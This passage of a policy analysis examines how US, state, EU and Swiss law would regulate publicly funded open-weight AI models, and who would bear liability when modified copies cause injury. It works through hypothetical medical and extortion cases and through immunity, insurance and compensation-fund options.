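Officials showed the detailed framework to AI companies privately on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covered only closed-source models and specified that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had since told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) summarised a WIRED story that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

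It is unclear whether that has happened. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and officials appear to have announced nothing about open models since. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

Including open models in the review would only partly cover Genesis-Science-1. The order's benchmarks measure hacking ability, but the model's unusual data may matter most in chemistry or biology. The order also does not name the Department of Energy among the agencies that will design the review framework, though the department could ask Arcee for a copy of the model without it.

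The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres check the assessments, because the centres don't depend on the developers for money. A funder that both wrote its own release tests and judged the results would be open to the same criticism.

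### State laws on frontier developers

California and New York have passed laws on AI models trained with the most computation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Both reserve their strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

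California's law has applied since January 2026. The law firm ZwillGen explains that every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report with a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and how to contact the developer. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits. These begin in 2028 and apply only to large frontier developers.

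None of these laws is likely to affect Apertus or the released Olmo models. At the rates used above, computing for a model at the 10^26 threshold would cost about $208 million, more than the $152 million that the NSF and Nvidia are giving Ai2. Arcee spent about $20 million on all its 2025 models, so Genesis-Science-1 will probably stay below that threshold too. Genesis-Science-1 could still cross the European threshold, which corresponds to about $21 million.

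| Law | University | National laboratory | Small company such as Arcee |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies if it publishes a general-purpose model in the EU | Applies if it is the provider | Applies; safety duties above 10^25 operations |
| US federal review | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary; open models reportedly excluded in August |
| California | Applies above 10^26 operations | Doubtful | Basic duties above 10^26 operations |
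| New York | Exempt for academic research | Doubtful | Basic duties above 10^26 operations |
| Illinois | Audits only if it counts as a large developer | Doubtful | No audits below the revenue line |

California has no exemption for universities, as Morrison Foerster notes. A major research university can take in several billion dollars a year, so if it trained a frontier model, it might be regulated in the same class as OpenAI. New York exempts universities only under certain conditions, according to the National Law Review. These state laws may not apply to national laboratories, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's own work without permission from Congress. That protection can extend to the contractors that run most of the laboratories.

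According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host or use other people's models do not count as frontier developers under New York law. The state laws also focus on disasters. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only California's attorney general can enforce that law, so an injured person has to sue on other grounds.

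### An injury in Lyon

Imagine that a hobbyist in Lisbon fine-tunes a future version of Apertus on posts from a herbal medicine forum and uploads the result to Hugging Face. An online pharmacy in Lyon downloads the model and uses it to launch a customer chat service in 2027. The service tells Claire Morel, a retired teacher, that she can safely take a herbal remedy with her blood thinner. She has a serious bleed, and her losses come to €80,000.

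Claire should start with a claim against the pharmacy. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Assuming France has written the directive into its own law, Claire has to prove that the pharmacy's service was defective and caused her injury, but not that the pharmacy was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once she shows that it is likely. The court can also order the pharmacy to hand over evidence. The pharmacy owes her full compensation even if the hobbyist contributed to the fault, though it can try to recover some of the money from him.

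Because the hobbyist substantially changed the model, the directive would normally treat him as a manufacturer. But it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Claire would have to rely on ordinary French law, which makes people liable for damage they cause through their own fault. She might succeed if he had described the model as medically reviewed, but he probably couldn't pay €80,000.

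Hugging Face would rely on the EU's Digital Services Act, which shields a host from liability for illegal content if the host doesn't know about it and acts promptly after finding out. It is also unclear whether bad advice about herbs makes a model illegal. Claire would have a stronger case if a doctor had reported the model to Hugging Face months earlier and nobody had responded.

ETH Zurich and EPFL would benefit from the open-source exclusion as well. According to the directive's explanatory text, when a business builds free software into a commercial product, the business rather than the original maker is liable for the software's defects. But supplying software in return for personal data counts as commercial unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability, so the Apertus email list needs care under this law too. Arcee and Domyn would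 find it harder than a university to claim the exclusion, because they publish weights as part of their business.

If Claire sued the two institutes for carelessness instead, she would have to find out what they tested and show that a better test would have protected her. The developers could also point out that the hobbyist's training, not theirs, introduced the forum's advice. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made claims like hers easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

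### The same injury in Ohio

An American victim would probably sue for negligence. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused her injury. To judge whether a precaution was necessary, American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. If a $20,000 test of medical advice would remove a 1% chance of $5 million in injuries, the expected loss is $50,000, and a developer who skips the test is careless.

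Causation is harder to prove. The victim has to show that she would not have been injured if the developer had taken care. If three other open models give the same bad advice, the developer may argue that the pharmacy would have used one of those and injured her anyway. A low marginal risk can therefore support the decision to publish and also weaken a victim's claim.

In a negligence claim, a tampering evaluation helps show that the developer took care, but it also proves that the developer knew what a modified copy could do. A lawyer might therefore advise a university not to write the findings down. The university can't follow that advice if its funder requires the evaluation and publishes a summary.

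The victim might also claim that the model was a defective product, which can spare her from proving carelessness. American courts have long hesitated to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them, but suggested that software might be different. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, over features of its app, and against Google, as an alleged supplier of components. The parties later settled, leaving open whether an AI model itself is a product.

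### Suing the US government

If the model were Genesis-Science-1, the victim might consider suing the Department of Energy. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, but several exceptions would make her claim harder to bring.

The most important exception protects "discretionary" decisions. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that a court first asks whether an official had a choice, and then whether the choice was one of public policy. A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving safety data that the rules required. The Court held that the exception would not protect the government if the family was right, because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

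Deciding to fund an open-weight model, and weighing its benefits against its risks, is almost certainly a policy choice. The department has also published no release criteria for Genesis-Science-1, so no one can accuse it of breaking them. If it required officials to withhold approval until a test was complete, and an official approved the release without that test, a victim could cite the *Berkovitz* decision against the department. Agencies therefore have some legal reason to keep their release conditions vague. Congress could remove that incentive by requiring the tests itself.

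The victim would also have to show that a federal employee was negligent. The Act does not cover contractors, which would exclude Arcee and nearly all scientists at the national laboratories. In *United States v. Orleans* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a community agency's staff were not federal employees, even though the agency received federal funding and had to meet federal standards, because the federal government did not supervise their daily work. The same reasoning would apply to the universities and institutes that receive most grants.

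Claire could not use the Act either. It bars claims that arise in a foreign country, and in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Court applied this to any injury suffered abroad, even when officials had made the mistake in the United States. The American government can therefore publish weights worldwide but be sued only over injuries suffered in the United States.

Arcee might have its own defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). In that case, a Marine's helicopter crashed into the sea, and he drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor warned of dangers that only it knew about. Some courts have applied this defence to non-military contractors. But the department has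 described what it wants from Genesis-Science-1 in broad terms and left the training to Arcee, so Arcee could hardly claim that the government had dictated the fault. A list of minimum tests probably wouldn't help Arcee much either, because Arcee could still choose to run more.

### Swiss and European public bodies

Swiss law is more favorable to victims in one respect. Under the federal Government Liability Act, the Confederation is liable for damage that its officials unlawfully cause in their official work, even if no individual was at fault. An autonomous body with a public task is liable first for damage caused by its own people, and the Confederation covers what the body can't pay. The two federal institutes would probably come under this rule, although a court might treat publishing software as a private matter and apply ordinary civil law. For Apertus, the developer and the main funder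 are partly the same defendant, because CSCS belongs to ETH Zurich.

Claire would still have to show that publishing the model was unlawful and caused her injury. Swiss courts generally regard physical injury as unlawful in itself, while a purely financial loss is unlawful only if somebody broke a rule meant to prevent it. Causation would be her main difficulty. A Swiss court asks whether an act would tend to produce such a result in the ordinary course of events, and another person's serious misconduct can break the causal link. The pharmacy may have broken it by offering medical advice from a model that a stranger had trained on forum posts.

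The EU can also be liable for harm its institutions cause, but only if they commit a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals. No such rule specifies what EuroHPC must test before it gives a project computing time. Someone injured by EUROPA would have a better chance suing Domyn than suing the EU.

### When a criminal uses the model

An extortionist who downloads the hobbyist's model and uses it to attack a dental clinic in Lyon, costing the clinic €80,000, has committed a crime and is liable for the loss. Executive Order 14409 directs American prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the police may never identify the extortionist, and if they do, he may live in a country that won't extradite him.

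In the clinic's case, there is no business like the pharmacy to sue instead. The Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial losses or data used for work. American courts also usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. The clinic might argue that the developers should have foreseen the crime, and courts sometimes hold a defendant liable when the risk of such a crime is what made its conduct careless. But the clinic would first have to show which model the extortionist used, and it could rarely do so.

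Victims of ordinary ransomware already face much the same gap, but open weights may widen it, since there may be no hosting company's logs to search. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake may be able to identify and sue the person who made it. She can also claim for a medically recognised psychological injury under the new directive, but the open-source exclusion would protect a university that published the image model for free.

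### Immunity, insurance and compensation

The Trump administration's March plan calls on Congress to shield developers from lawsuits and override state laws on their liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The law firm Proskauer notes that Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, from the same week, takes a different approach to liability. That bill is unlikely to advance in its current form, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

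A narrower proposal would shield only developers whose models pass set tests from liability. American medical device law offers a precedent. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a device's approval under the strictest federal procedure blocks most state claims that its design was unsafe. The Court noted that officials spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such application. Similar immunity would give a university a strong reason to submit its model for testing. But people can modify an open-weight model after release in ways they can't modify a heart catheter, and the original's test results would not lessen the harm to someone injured by a modified version.

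IAPP reports that a bipartisan House draft would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year and would shield the auditors from liability. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft would restrict state laws for three years. One of the draft's sponsors introduced a related bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If a funder gave both the developer and the tester immunity from liability, neither would lose money over a careless test. Auditors may need some protection to take on difficult work, but immunity should at least end when someone conceals a result or skips a required step.

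Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm even if it had taken every precaution. The economic argument for it is that a developer who has to pay for injuries will consider them when deciding whether to publish. This works well for a company that sells access to its model, but a university that gives its model away would pay for the harm and receive none of the benefit.

If a university publishes a model that would bring the public €1.8 million in extra benefit and cause €1 million in expected harm, society gains €800,000.

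| Who pays for harm | Cost to the university | Victims' compensation | Does the university publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because of immunity | None | None | Yes |
| The university | €1 million | €1 million | Probably not |
| The government | None | €1 million | Yes, if the government agrees |

Making the government pay for harm gives the better result here because the government represents both the people who benefit and those who might be hurt. If the expected harm were €2.5 million, the government would have a reason to refuse release, whereas a university with immunity might publish the model anyway and leave the public €700,000 worse off.

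The government could pay through a compensation fund. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a 75-cent tax on each dose for every disease it prevents. Claimants don't have to prove fault. A European fund that took 1% of OpenEuroLLM's €37.4 million budget would have €374,000, enough for four injuries like Claire's. The fund would need a government guarantee in case of a disaster.

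The larger difficulty is deciding whom to pay. A medical record shows which vaccine a patient received, but few victims of fraud could show which model wrote the email that deceived them. A fund would therefore work mainly for injuries from known services, where the victim can often already sue a business. It would be most useful when that business had closed or had no insurance. It might also help people depicted by deepfake models like those Hawkins and colleagues studied, since many of those models were openly labelled with the name of the person depicted and the model they were built on.

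Requiring the developer to buy insurance could also guarantee that money was available, and an insurer might ask harder questions than a grant officer. But insurers set prices from past losses, and open text models have almost no record of claims. Neither an insurer nor the government could estimate the chance of a rare disaster, so the insurer would probably cap its payments and exclude such disasters. Insurance makes more sense for the pharmacy, whose risks are easier to judge and which can choose a safer model if the premium is too high.

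### Whether liability would deter universities

Existing law has not stopped ETH Zurich, EPFL and Ai2 from releasing open-weight models without any special immunity. There appears to be no public record of a court ordering a university to pay for harm done with its open weights. The Apertus usage policy asks users to cover claims that third parties bring against ETH Zurich and EPFL, but a victim who never agreed to the policy can still sue both institutions.

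A single lawsuit could change this. A university may win and still spend more on lawyers than the roughly $100,000 it costs to test a model like Apertus. Small teams would worry most, particularly about reference models that few people use and probably do the least harm. A new strict liability rule for every free model would make these teams bear a cost they can't predict or pass on to customers.

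In the grant agreement, the funder can promise to pay claims and legal costs unless the developer hid a test result or ignored a release condition. The university could then publish without risking its own budget, and there would be money to pay a victim who won in court. The promise would not help the dental clinic, which has nobody it could successfully sue.

Federal law generally forbids American agencies to make open-ended promises to pay future claims unless Congress permits it. Congress did so in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which the Department of Energy agrees to cover its contractors' liability for nuclear accidents. The contractors that run the department's laboratories have worked under that arrangement for decades.
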